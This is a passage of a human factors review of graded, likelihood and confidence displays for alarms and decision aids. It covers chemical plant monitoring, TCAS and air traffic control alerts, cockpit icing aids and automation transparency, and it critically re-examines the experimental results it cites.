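threshold = d′/2 + ln[(normal cases × C_false) / (critical cases × C_miss)] / d′

The threshold is measured in standard deviations above the average normal reading, and "ln" is the natural logarithm. With 70 normal containers for every 30 faulty ones, and equal costs for a miss and a needless repair, the ideal threshold is 1.35. The conservative threshold was about 1.0 and the liberal one about −0.1. If a miss cost ten times as much as a needless repair, the ideal would be almost exactly 0, close to the liberal threshold.

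Acting on an alert would then be worthwhile above a PPV of 9 percent. All the yellow warnings, which most of the four-stage group ignored, would be worth acting on. An operator who responded to every alert would cause 49 units of harm, compared with 81 for one who followed the conservative alarm. The two policies cause equal harm when a miss is about 4.7 times as bad as a needless repair. Above that ratio, the conservative alarm can no longer match the best results possible with the graded systems, because it doesn't alert the operator to faults among the yellow cases.

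Rarer faults, by contrast, raise the ideal threshold. If 1 percent of containers were faulty and a miss were ten times as bad as a needless repair, the ideal threshold would be 2.2, stricter than any in the experiment. A miss would have to be about 100 times as bad for the ideal threshold to fall to 0.84, near that of the conservative alarm. The stricter alarm could therefore be a good choice in a plant with rare faults, even if misses are fairly serious.

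### When operators can check

The ban on cross-checks also favoured the conservative alarm. If students could have opened a picture of each container, a liberal or graded display would have directed them to 29 of the 30 faults. The conservative alarm would have directed them to 23, and they would have found the other seven only by checking some of the 66 containers with a green light. Zirk and colleagues therefore limit their advice to situations where nothing else, such as information for verifying alarms, can prevent the cry-wolf effect.

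Wickens and Colcombe studied student pilots who steered with a joystick while watching a small traffic display for aircraft on a collision course, so they could see the data underlying the alerts. One alerting system produced equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and another produced four false alarms for each miss. The pilots complied less with the second system, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers are justified in accepting more false alarms, because systems prone to misses appear to be harmful. Zirk and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, and the pilots' access to the traffic data could plausibly explain the difference. The evidence on steering is mixed, though. *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) reports four experiments with this kind of display in which higher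 false-alarm rates worsened performance on the other task.

In *A “Trust But Verify” Design for Course of Action Displays*, St. John, Manes and Osga suggest that when checking is possible, strong signals should stand out so that users can deal with them quickly, while weak ones should remain visible for users to examine at their discretion. A single strict threshold hides the weak signals, so an operator with time to spare has no guide to which of the silent cases are worth checking.

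Zirk and colleagues also doubt that developers will choose a strict threshold, which misses more events by design, when they could be held responsible for an event the alarm never signalled. The researchers see the four-stage system as a compromise, because it keeps the liberal first threshold and people still respond to its strongest alerts. They make an exception for some medical alarms. If a patient is deteriorating steadily, a stricter threshold only delays the alarm, and the delay may be acceptable if there are fewer false alarms.

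Another option is to let operators set the threshold. Zirk and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people given the choice preferred conservative settings, but they note that few experiments have tested adjustable alarms. Operators may also base their choice more on how annoying false alarms are than on the harm a miss would do to someone else.

### How many stages

The comparison with a conservative alarm does not show how many levels a graded display should have. In *The more the better?*, Balaud and Manzey (2015) gave 48 people a likelihood alarm with three, four or five stages in a multi-task simulation. People made a higher percentage of correct decisions with four or five stages than with three, but the difference between four and five was not significant. Balaud and Manzey recommend four stages. Their experiment had no conservative binary alarm, so the people with more stages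 may have benefited from a better-placed dividing line, as in the plant.

In Shurtleff (1991), participants classified polygons as friend or foe with an aid that gave the probability of a foe in two, four, six or eight categories. According to Zirk and colleagues, performance was significantly better with four and eight categories than with two, but the graded aids did not differ from one another. Two categories were worse when the polygons were hard to tell apart. When the task was easier, neither the two-category nor the eight-category group differed significantly from the others in sensitivity.

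Sensitivity did not fall as Shurtleff had expected it would with too many categories, but response times rose as the number of categories increased from four to six to eight. The increase was in line with Hick's law, under which each doubling of the number of options adds a constant amount of time. An extra level can therefore be a poor choice for a cockpit or a car, where the operator may have only seconds, even if it does not reduce accuracy.

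Participants in Shurtleff's experiments also reported foes too readily when the aid put the probability at around 20 percent, whereas students in the plant ignored warnings of about the same reliability. The students had only the warnings to go on, while Shurtleff's participants also saw the polygon and may have given their own impression too much weight. The contrast suggests that an alert level with a given PPV will not produce the same behaviour in every task.

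St. John and Manes (2002) used six levels to mark likely locations in a visual search task. Participants could hold the mouse over a location for one second to see it more clearly, and could use the levels to decide where to look first. They did better than people with a binary aid. Wickens and Colcombe point out that the participants had no other task, which limits how far the results apply to busy operators. Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, adds that the graded markers helped only when they were reliable, and that they complicated people's search paths. Neither this experiment nor Shurtleff's included a three-stage display, so the gains could come from grading in general, and a simpler scale might have worked as well.

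### Where the thresholds go

If grading mainly compensates for a threshold that is too low, it should help less when the binary alarm is not prone to false alarms. An experiment by Clark, Peyton and Bustamante fits this prediction. They tested graded versions of a system prone to false alarms and a system prone to misses, and Swanson reports that the levels improved decisions only with the system prone to false alarms.

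In her own experiment, for a master's thesis, Swanson asked 115 students to imagine they were doctors and look for an abnormal cell among five irregular shapes, shown for two seconds. Half of the images contained one. Before each image, most students saw the output of an aid with a d′ of 2. The binary aid's threshold was midway between its average readings for images with and without an abnormal cell, which is ideal when both states are equally common and both errors equally bad. The binary aid was right 84 percent of the time.

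Three other groups had aids with two thresholds, an equal distance on either side of the midpoint. Readings above both produced the verdict "abnormal", readings below both produced "normal", and readings in between produced no verdict. Moving the thresholds apart makes the verdicts more reliable but less frequent:

| Distance between thresholds | Images with a verdict | Verdicts that were right |
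|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary) | 100% | 84% |
| 0.75 standard deviations | 82% | 90% |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 64% | 94% |
| 2.25 standard deviations | 47% | 96% |

Students with any aid detected abnormal cells better than those without one. The graded aids together had a slight, non-significant advantage over the binary aid (p = 0.15). The distance between the thresholds had no significant effect either, whether Swanson tested for a steady trend or for an intermediate distance that worked best. Students also did not agree with correct verdicts significantly more often when they came from the graded aids rather than the binary one.

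A small true difference could easily have gone undetected with 23 students per group. Meyer and Kuchar calculated that even a fully continuous aid with a d′ of 2, used by an operator with a d′ of 1, would raise their joint sensitivity only about 9 percent above that achieved with a binary aid. Swanson's wider middle category also gave students less information, since the most cautious aid gave no verdict on more than half of the images. Swanson describes an earlier baggage-screening experiment in which McCarley (2009) found that people were more willing to use a graded aid than a binary one, but preferred a graded aid that gave a verdict more often.

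Swanson removed the aids for the last 50 images to see what students had learned during the first 150. The aids' frequent verdicts might have taught students what abnormal cells look like, or might have made practice unnecessary. Students who had used aids scored slightly higher than those who had practised alone, but the differences were not significant. The graded groups learned about as much as the binary group.

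## Traffic alerts in cockpits and air traffic control

Airline pilots fly with a staged alerting system, the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks the transponder signals of nearby aircraft and warns the crew in two steps. It first issues a traffic advisory, which points out an aircraft that may become a threat. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots how to change their vertical speed, for example by climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. Both stages depend mainly on how many seconds remain until the two aircraft are closest, so the alerts are graded by urgency.

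Pilots must respond differently to the two stages. The international rules quoted in *ACAS Bulletin 19* forbid them to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. They must follow the controller's instructions, and should ask the controller if in doubt. They may depart from those instructions only on a resolution advisory, and guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, requires them to respond to it immediately. In the chemical plant, by contrast, participants without cross-checks chose between the same two actions whether the light was amber or red. TCAS traffic advisories should cause no needless manoeuvres if crews obey the rule, but some crews don't. The bulletin describes one that stopped its descent because of a traffic advisory.

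### What pilots do after a resolution advisory

EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic management, warns in *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2022) that poor responses to resolution advisories would seriously reduce the safety benefit of TCAS. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022) used radar recordings from core European airspace to measure how common such responses are. Slides on the work, *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020), illustrate the scoring with an advisory to climb. Pilots who climbed at 1,200 to 2,200 feet per minute were counted as following the advisory. A slower climb counted as too weak, a faster one as excessive, and a descent as opposite.

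Over 12 months, pilots followed 38 percent of advisories correctly and moved in the opposite direction after 34 percent, according to IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations. In the remaining 28 percent, the response was too weak or excessive. Some pilots responded late. Twelve seconds after the advisory, markedly more pilots were following it, but almost a third of advisories were still not flown correctly and the share of excessive responses had doubled.

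The figures also depend on how strictly compliance is scored. A descending aircraft needs time to reverse after TCAS issues a climb advisory, so a reading taken too early will count a pilot who is already following the advisory as disobeying it. IATA describes two scoring methods, one of which gives credit to pilots who have had to change their vertical speed a great deal. Scoring can't explain the most serious cases, though. EUROCONTROL analysed 90 en-route losses of separation and placed seven in the most severe category. In two of those seven, the crew had failed to follow a resolution advisory, and only luck prevented a collision.

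The radar study did not examine why pilots failed to comply, but incomplete training may be part of the reason. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that training covers the less common and more demanding advisories, such as a climb through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30 percent of the time.

These results look very different from those in the plant, where people acted on 99 percent of red alarms, but acting there meant clicking a button. A crew must move a large aircraft in the right direction, at the right rate, within seconds, so they can intervene poorly even when they do not doubt the alert. The field data also do not show what the first stage, the traffic advisory, contributes, because they include no comparison with crews who received only resolution advisories. The traffic advisory may prepare pilots to act, or it may give them time to form their own plan, which the resolution advisory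 then contradicts.

### Three alert levels on a traffic display

Wickens and Colcombe directly compared two and three alert states, using a display meant to warn pilots earlier than TCAS does. Forecasts are less certain further ahead, so such a display produces more false alerts. The researchers expected a third state to help pilots cope with them.

Two experiments each tested 12 student pilots. The pilots had to steer a cursor to keep it inside a rectangle while a new aircraft appeared on the traffic display every 10 seconds. They also had to click on any aircraft that would come within three miles of their own, using the left or right mouse button to show which way it should turn. A three-mile ring on the display helped them judge. The binary system gave a red border or a voice saying "conflict, conflict". The three-state system added an amber border or the words "traffic, traffic" for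 aircraft that would pass at three or four miles, close to the dividing line.

Every pilot used both systems, with visual and spoken alerts, and with an easy and a hard version of the steering task. The first experiment used a neutral threshold, which gave the binary system as many false alarms as misses. The second used a liberal threshold, which gave it four times as many false alarms as misses. The table gives the published counts for one 14-minute run. The counts for the binary system with the liberal threshold come from Colcombe's dissertation, which match the article's description better than those in the article's table. The counts for the three-state system add up to 83 aircraft, although the pilots saw 80.

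| Threshold | Display | Output | Aircraft | Conflicts | Share in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Binary | Alarm | 46 | 36 | 78% |
| Neutral | Binary | No alarm | 34 | 10 | 29% |
| Neutral | Three states | Alarm | 37 | 30 | 81% |
| Neutral | Three states | Warning | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| Neutral | Three states | No alert | 25 | 7 | 28% |
| Liberal | Binary | Alarm | 52 | 36 | 69% |
| Liberal | Binary | No alarm | 28 | 4 | 14% |
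| Liberal | Three states | Alarm | 42 | 30 | 71% |
| Liberal | Three states | Warning | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Liberal | Three states | No alert | 21 | 3 | 14% |

The third state brought no general benefit in either experiment. With the neutral threshold, pilots detected conflicts equally well with both systems, but their steering error was about 7 percent larger with three states. They responded to conflicts faster with three states when steering was easy and more slowly when it was hard. With the liberal threshold, pilots steered equally well with both systems, but the third state made them less accurate at detecting conflicts when steering was hard. With only twelve pilots each, the experiments could have missed a modest benefit, but several of the drawbacks were large enough to be statistically significant.

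Lowering the threshold had much larger effects. The pilots' sensitivity to conflicts rose from a d′ of 1.89 to 3.38, and their steering error fell by 11 percent. The binary alarm's d′ rose only from 1.33 to 1.54, too little to account for the pilots' improvement. Wickens and Colcombe say that the improvement remains partly unexplained. Different pilots used the two thresholds, so differences between the groups may account for some of the gap. The results in Colcombe's dissertation also show that steering improved, although its abstract states that more false alarms made steering worse.

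With the neutral threshold, spoken alerts worked better than coloured ones (a d′ of 2.14 against 1.37) and did not disturb steering, which makes sense if the pilots' eyes were busy and their ears were free. With the liberal threshold, which produced more frequent alerts, the advantage in accuracy almost vanished and steering was slightly worse with the voice, though only marginally significantly so. The drawbacks of the third state appeared mostly in the visual version. Six people in a preliminary test responded faster to the colours than to the voice, so the colours were not hard to notice.

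### Slower responses with nothing gained

Colcombe's dissertation includes two further experiments, again with 12 pilots each and the liberal threshold, but with mental arithmetic instead of steering. Pilots heard or saw pairs of numbers for heading, altitude and airspeed, such as "heading, 270, 200", and had to report the three differences. They took more than a second longer to respond to conflicts when the alerts had three states rather than two (8.5 seconds against 7.4 when they heard the numbers, and 8.4 against 7.1 when they saw them). The third state improved detection in one case, when both the numbers and the alerts were spoken. It made no overall difference to the arithmetic.

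Colcombe also looked separately at the warnings, where the third state should have been most useful. A pilot who sees amber can finish a calculation or steady the aircraft before looking at the traffic, which should protect the other task. Pilots did delay their responses to warnings in two experiments. In the second, they took 12.9 seconds to respond to a conflict with a warning and 9.8 seconds to respond to the same conflict with a binary alarm. In the third, they took 10.9 and 7.4 seconds. The first and fourth experiments showed no significant difference.

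The delay did not improve performance on the other task. Steering was no better during warnings than during binary alarms for the same aircraft, and arithmetic in the third experiment was slightly but not significantly worse (84 percent correct against 88). Colcombe measured response time from when an aircraft appeared on the display, and every alert came five seconds before the closest approach, so a three-second delay would use up more than half of the time the alert gave.

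More false alerts also slowed the pilots by about a second, but only when steering was easy or the display had three states. The third state therefore failed to protect them from the cry-wolf effect and may have made it worse. Judging by the table, this may be because splitting the alerts gave pilots hardly more reason to trust an alarm. The share of true alarms rose only from 78 to 81 percent with the neutral threshold and from 69 to 71 percent with the liberal one, compared with a rise from 43 to 88 percent in the plant. About half of the warnings were true, which is the least helpful proportion for deciding whether to act. Pilots still had to look at the traffic, and more often, because the three-state system gave 58 alerts per run instead of 46 with the neutral threshold, and 62 instead of 52 with the liberal one.

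The three-state system also seems to have had a weaker detector. In the first experiment, its d′ calculated from the counts was 1.2 at the upper threshold and 1.0 at the lower one, compared with 1.3 for the binary system. In the second experiment, the values were 1.0 and 1.4, compared with 1.5. Wickens and Colcombe give the three-state system's d′ in the first experiment as 1.15 in one place and about 1.55 in another, and the counts support the lower figure.

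### Did these alerts grade likelihood?

Wickens and Colcombe call their three-state system a likelihood alert, but its levels were based on how close the other aircraft would pass. A pilot could easily take amber to mean "less urgent" and leave it for later, even though half of the amber alerts were real conflicts. If the display had shown "50 percent likely", the same pilot might have looked immediately, because even odds of a conflict warrant a check. On this view, the experiments tested urgency and provide little evidence about likelihood alarms.

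The objection probably explains the slow responses to warnings, but it explains less of the overall result because the levels did indicate how likely a conflict was. In the first experiment, 81 percent of alarms, 48 percent of warnings and 28 percent of silent cases were conflicts. The levels did not grade urgency, since alarms and warnings both came five seconds before the closest approach. Colcombe suggests time to closest passage as a further basis for a third level.

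The difference in reliability between alert levels may matter more than what the levels were meant to express. In Bustamante and Bliss's engine task, where grading did help, 88 percent of high-level alarms were true, compared with 5 percent of low-level ones. Relabelling the alerts in Wickens and Colcombe's study would not have given the pilots such a clear division.

The pilots could also see the traffic for themselves, and Colcombe gives this and the simplicity of the decision as likely reasons for the lack of benefit. Wiczorek and Manzey's results only partly fit this explanation. In the plant, grading reduced wrong decisions only when people could not check, but it helped them with their second task whether or not they could check. Checking there took a click and a count of green marks, while the pilots only had to glance at the ring, so a third level could save them less effort.

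Wickens and Colcombe warn that conflicts were far more common in their task than in real airspace. Where conflicts are rare, pilots might benefit more from an alert level that distinguishes the few credible alerts from the rest.

### Controllers and alerts that need no action

Air traffic controllers already receive many alerts that require no intervention. Their two main alerts are the conflict alert, for aircraft that may come too close to each other, and the minimum safe altitude warning, for aircraft that may come too close to the ground. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), as cited in *Signal Design Handbook* (Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, 2025), estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of altitude alerts for aircraft en route required no intervention. Nearer to airports, the figures were 44 and 61 percent.

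In *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) analysed recordings from American facilities and found that controllers did not respond to most alerts. This does not necessarily indicate complacency, because few of the alerts required a response. But IFATCA reports that nuisance alerts have led some air navigation providers to switch off their safety systems completely.

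Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin wrote their handbook for the US Federal Aviation Administration, though its views are their own. They suggest that a display could show the system's confidence in a predicted hazard, such as a loss of separation, and that this might improve controllers' trust. They report no test of this design idea.

Whether it would work depends on why the unneeded alerts occur. The handbook distinguishes false alarms, which sound when no threshold has been crossed, from nuisance alarms, which correctly report a crossed threshold in a situation that needs no response. For example, two aircraft turning towards parallel runways may briefly head straight at each other. An alerting system that extends their current paths will predict a collision with high confidence, although the controller knows that both will keep turning. In other cases the controller has already dealt with the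 problem but has no way of entering this into the system. A confidence score based on radar tracks alone would not help in either case, because the system would first need information about what pilots and controllers intend.

Bad data cause a similar problem. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts that a system in West African upper airspace issued over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, and one cause was that the system misaligned position data from different sensors. If an aircraft appears in the wrong place, it can seem certain to collide with another, and a graded display would give the false alert its highest level.

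Controllers' responses may also depend on more than an alert's reliability. According to the handbook, they often consider altitude alerts more urgent than conflict alerts and may respond to them faster, even though a larger share of altitude alerts needs no action. Controllers would have to weigh an added confidence level against what they already believe about the danger.

### Warnings in quick succession

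Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, used eye tracking to study how people miss warnings on a controller's screen. After training, 26 postgraduates with no experience as controllers watched a 50-minute recording of simulated air traffic and counted aircraft entering, taking off and landing. They also had to record the type of each of 189 warnings, which appeared one at a time for 10 seconds each. Sixty-eight of the warnings, which the researchers call continuous, came immediately after another, and the other 121 came after a random interval.

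The researchers sorted failures into three types, one for each level of Endsley's situation awareness. Never looking at a warning counted as a failure of perception, looking but recording nothing as a failure of comprehension, and recording the wrong type as a failure to anticipate what the warning implied. There were 328, 109 and 95 of these failures respectively, together about 11 percent of all warnings. Most missed warnings were ones that people never looked at, which a more noticeable display might help with. Response times alone would not have distinguished these from warnings that people saw but failed to take in.

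With continuous warnings, participants more often looked without recording anything, and less often recorded the wrong type. Li and colleagues conclude that a steady flow of warnings weakens awareness of each warning but improves anticipation. The evidence for weaker awareness is better than the evidence for improved anticipation. Participants never predicted what the aircraft would do next, so Li and colleagues inferred better anticipation from the drop in wrong entries. Participants who were unsure of a warning's type may also have skipped it when the next one arrived, which would turn a wrong entry into a missing one. The paper reports no significance test for the numbers of failures, and there were fewer continuous warnings, so one would expect fewer wrong entries anyway.

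Li and colleagues also trained a computer model to recognise the type of failure from eye movements. Its precision reached 80 percent when its input also included whether the warning was continuous. The model easily identified warnings that nobody looked at, because the researchers had defined them by the absence of a gaze and gave it the number of gazes. It was less able to tell wrong entries from correct ones, which a system that repeats misunderstood warnings would need to do.

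The experiment varied how closely warnings followed one another, not their grade. Two of the eight warning types were emergencies and appeared in red, while the rest were blue. The analysis did not compare the colours, so it cannot show whether people still notice a red warning among many blue ones.

It does point to a risk for graded displays that add a lower alert level to existing alarms, as the three-state traffic display did. The extra alerts make it more likely that one will directly follow another, and people may then look at an alert without registering it. Comparisons of graded and binary displays should keep the number and spacing of alerts equal to separate the effect of the levels from the effect of crowding.

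## A confidence display for pilots in icing conditions

Researchers have tested whether pilots make better decisions when an aid that helps them deal with icing also displays its confidence level. As with other advisory cockpit aids, the pilot decides each time whether to take the advice, whereas the crew must follow a TCAS resolution advisory.

Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the tail, call for partly opposite actions. Ice on the wings can make them stall, or lose lift, at speeds that would normally be safe, and the pilot then has to lower the nose and add power. The tailplane normally pushes the tail down to balance the aircraft. If ice makes the tailplane stall, often after the pilot extends the flaps for landing, the nose drops, and the pilot has to pull back and retract the flaps. A pilot who mistakes one stall for the other will make a wing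 stall worse by pulling back or steepen the dive by pushing forward. Pilots often can't see the tail from the cockpit, so they may have to judge where the ice is from how the aircraft handles.

*Presenting in-flight icing information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2002) describes a system then under development that would alert crews when ice starts to build up and indicate how it affects the aircraft. Any such system will sometimes be wrong, and a pilot who follows a wrong recommendation may cause a stall.

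### Fewer stalls with updated confidence

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested an icing aid based on a neural network, a computer model that learns from examples. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, a dissertation that reviews the experiment, reports that the aid was 70 percent reliable overall and that the updated display showed its confidence for the current trial and the four before it.

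The pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. Price adds that the other group made twice as many errors on the main task and was more likely to follow wrong advice, especially when task load was high. A display that made pilots distrust all advice would also make them less likely to follow wrong advice, but they would lose the benefit of right advice. The lower number of stalls suggests that the confidence display did more good than harm.

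Showing the aid's confidence could improve a pilot's first decision. Suppose, as an invented example, that the aircraft's handling makes tailplane ice seem twice as likely as wing ice, but the aid indicates wing ice. If the pilot knows only that the aid is right 70 percent of the time, and the aid's evidence is independent of the pilot's, the combined probability of wing ice is 54 percent, so the pilot should narrowly side with the aid. If the aid shows 90 percent confidence, the probability rises to 82 percent. If it shows 60 percent confidence, the probability falls to 43 percent, and the pilot should overrule the aid.

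A pilot with no other evidence would gain less from the display. Suppose the aid is right 90 percent of the time in half of the 28 approaches and 50 percent of the time in the other half, for an average of 70 percent. In the uncertain half, the opposite action is no more likely to be right than the recommended one, so the pilot has no reason to prefer it. But about seven of the eight or so wrong recommendations fall in that half, so the pilot could use the display to decide when to watch closely for signs that the first action is not working.

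McGuirl and Sarter's pilots were more likely to reverse their first response to an icing condition when it did not produce the desired result if they saw updated confidence. The chemical plant experiments could not measure this part of intervention quality, because participants made a single decision about each container. A full measure would also include how long pilots took to reverse and how often they abandoned a correct action too early. Counting only reversals of failed actions could favor a display that made pilots too ready to change their response.

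The pilots who saw updated confidence also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is a little surprising, since the other group had been told the aid's overall accuracy. Pilots may revise that figure after a few memorable successes or failures, and a display that marks some advice as doubtful could make the failures less misleading.

It is less clear whether the display took attention away from other tasks. Price reports that pilots also had to watch for an equipment failure, which occurred once per session, and that everyone in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took the equal results as a sign that the confidence display added no burden. Price objects that the test cannot show whether one display demands more attention than another, because everyone failed it.

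The aid's confidence was also unusually trustworthy. According to Price, McGuirl and Sarter defined it as "an accurate system-generated prediction of its own accuracy". A neural network in actual use could report high confidence in a wrong answer, particularly in weather unlike its training examples. The experiment therefore shows what pilots can do with good confidence information, but not how they would perform with a poorly calibrated display.

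### Showing the problem or the remedy

Both of McGuirl and Sarter's groups had an aid, so comparing them cannot show whether pilots would have done better without one. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) included that comparison in an earlier experiment, in which 27 pilots, in three groups of nine, each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. One group had no aid. Another had a status display, which describes the problem, such as ice on the tailplane. The third had a command display, which recommends what to do about the problem, such as retracting the flaps.

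Pilots with either display handled the icing better than those without an aid when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. The drop in performance was particularly large with command displays and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can count on a perfectly reliable aid.

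Whether an imperfect aid is worth having depends on how often it is right and on how much its errors cost. Call the benefit of accurate information G, the harm of inaccurate information L, and the share of accurate information p. The aid helps on average if

p > L / (G + L)

If wrong information does twice as much harm as right information does good, an aid must be right more than 67 percent of the time to be worthwhile. If it does three times as much harm, the threshold rises to 75 percent. An aid with 70 percent reliability would therefore be worthwhile only in the first case. A confidence display can make an aid worthwhile by reducing the harm from wrong information, but only if it leads pilots to reject or reverse bad advice.

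This effect could be larger with a command display, because wrong commands did more harm to begin with. The number in "retract flaps, 55 percent" gives the pilot a reason to hesitate. But a command prompts immediate action, and a pilot under time pressure might carry it out without reading the number.

Pilots can also combine confidence with other evidence more easily when it is attached to a diagnosis rather than a command. A pilot who sees "tailplane ice, 55 percent" can compare that diagnosis with how the aircraft is handling, whereas a pilot given a command must first work out the diagnosis behind it. A low-confidence command also gives the pilot no alternative, and doing nothing may be the worst choice. A sensible design might show the likely location of the ice with a confidence level, and add a recommendation only when confidence is high. That would lower the risk of pilots obeying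 a wrong command, but it would give them less direct help in the most difficult cases.

### When people follow the number too loosely

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss had 41 students search simulated radar images, each shown for one second, for a hidden military target. On most trials, an aid then displayed its confidence that a target was present, as a number and a coloured bar, before the student answered "target" or "no target". The aid's confidence of 75, 50 or 25 percent matched the share of images that contained a target, so this was a likelihood display.

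The table gives average results for the clearer images, 24 at each confidence level. The correct and false answers come from combining the published response and false-alarm rates.

| Confidence shown | Images with a target | "Target" answers | False "target" answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 | 18.4 | 3.8 | 70% |
| 50% | 12 | 12.5 | 4.8 | 62% |
| 25% | 6 | 8.2 | 4.7 | 70% |

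Spain and Bliss conclude that students calibrated their compliance to the aid's confidence. The students answered "target" on 77, 52 and 34 percent of images, close to the displayed figures. But probability matching would also produce these rates. A student who ignored the images and always answered "target" when the aid showed 75 percent and "no target" when it showed 25 percent would have been right 75 percent of the time at both levels. The actual students, who also saw the images, were right only 70 percent of the time.

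The experiment offers weaker evidence for the drawback that Spain and Bliss emphasise. They found that students were more likely to report a target in an empty image when confidence was higher, and compare this to automation bias. Students did so in 63 percent of empty images at 75 percent confidence, compared with 26 percent at the lowest level, 25 percent confidence. But there were only six empty images at the higher level and 18 at the lower, so students made slightly fewer false reports at the higher level. It was also reasonable for students to report a target more readily when one was more likely to be there.

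Students responded differently to the same confidence number depending on how the aid was described to them. The researchers told some students that it was an advanced expert system and others that it was obsolete. When the images were poor and the aid showed 75 percent confidence, students answered "target" 85 percent of the time if told it was advanced and 74 percent if told it was obsolete. At 50 percent confidence, the figures were 66 and 53 percent. A confidence display may therefore not be enough to correct an aid's exaggerated reputation.

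### When confidence changes nothing

Price's own experiments tested confidence displays outside the cockpit and the military, using an aid that recommended a prescription drug plan. Choosing a plan involves comparing many options on several features. The first study measured how much attention was needed for different types of display, including numbers, bars, pie charts, colours, verbal categories and faces whose expressions showed the level of confidence. The second tested how displays affected trust and decisions.

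The type of display did not affect how much people said they trusted the aid or how much trust their behaviour showed. People with a confidence display also did not differ in trust or performance from those without one. Price doubts whether they used the confidence information at all, and suggests that they may have used the aid's reliability instead.

The difference between the tasks may explain part of the contrast with the icing experiment. Price distinguishes tasks in which people lack information from tasks in which they lack the capacity to process it. A pilot who cannot see the tailplane lacks information, and the aid's confidence supplies some. Someone choosing a drug plan already has a great deal of information and needs time and mental effort to compare it, so a confidence figure is one more item to consider.

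The consequences of an error also differ. A bad choice of plan costs money, perhaps months later, and participants in an experiment will not feel the effect. An aircraft starts to respond badly within seconds of a wrong action, and a pilot who has been warned that the advice is doubtful can use that response to correct the mistake. The benefit of a confidence display may depend on whether the user can check or reverse a decision. This is a guess, since the two experiments also used different people, displays and measures.

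Price recommends that designers test confidence displays against a group with no such display before investing in them, because accurate confidence estimates are difficult to produce. The advice also applies to McGuirl and Sarter's display, which, according to Price, combined current confidence with its recent history. Their comparison cannot show whether pilots needed the history or would have done as well with the current figure alone.

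### Confidence, state and reasons

Pilots could have fewer stalls just by learning when to ignore the aid, without understanding the icing any better, so researchers have to measure situation awareness directly to know whether a display improves it. They also need to distinguish between a description of the aircraft's state ("ice on the tailplane"), a reason that the pilot can check ("the nose responded unusually to the flaps"), and a confidence level ("70 percent confident"). The confidence level helps the pilot decide how much weight to give the diagnosis, but adds nothing to the pilot's picture of how the ice is affecting the aircraft.

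Experiments on transparency, meaning displays that show what an automated system is doing and why, usually mix the three. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments in safety-critical fields, about half of them military. The nine that measured situation awareness found either an improvement or no effect. When people had to respond to an automated system's proposals, as pilots do with an icing aid, more transparency generally helped them accept correct proposals and reject wrong ones. Only one experiment of this kind measured awareness. Scores improved when researchers paused the task to ask questions, but not when participants rated their own awareness.

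The reviewed experiments cannot isolate the effect of displaying confidence, because they typically added information in layers, starting with the system's current state or plan, then its reasons, and finally its projections together with its uncertainty. If awareness improves with the last layer, the projections alone may account for the improvement.

The review's nuclear control room experiments make it somewhat easier to distinguish the effect of reporting a system's state from that of explaining it. In one, operators who heard which equipment had failed and why reported better awareness. In another, operators were told only what had failed, and their awareness did not improve. In a third, researchers added separate displays showing what a plant-wide automated system was doing. Awareness did not improve, and operators detected fewer process deviations. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest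 that the operators may have struggled to monitor the plant and the automation at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away.

Most of the reviewed studies tested students or other non-experts, but later work has tested professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from a system designed to avoid collisions and groundings. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation covering this line of research, reports effects of transparency on situation awareness and task performance but not on mental workload.

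A US Army study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, appears at first to contradict these results. In it, 24 military aviators handled four simulated cockpit tasks at once. When an automated system estimated that their workload was too high, it either suggested taking over a task or took it over without asking, depending on the condition. In half of the sessions, a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the system would act, while in the other half aviators saw only switches.

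Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and reduced both understanding and anticipation. Their published averages support only part of this conclusion. The table shows the awareness scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, from questions asked while the simulation was frozen.

| Display | Handover | Understanding | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches only | Forced | 0.70 | 0.21 |
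| Switches only | Voluntary | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| With panel | Forced | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| With panel | Voluntary | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Pilots understood less with the panel, especially when handovers were forced, but they anticipated far more. Vogl and colleagues concluded the opposite about anticipation, seemingly because they reversed a sign. They used a combined score to separate the two displays, and sessions without the panel scored higher on it. They took this to mean better anticipation, but more anticipation lowers the score.

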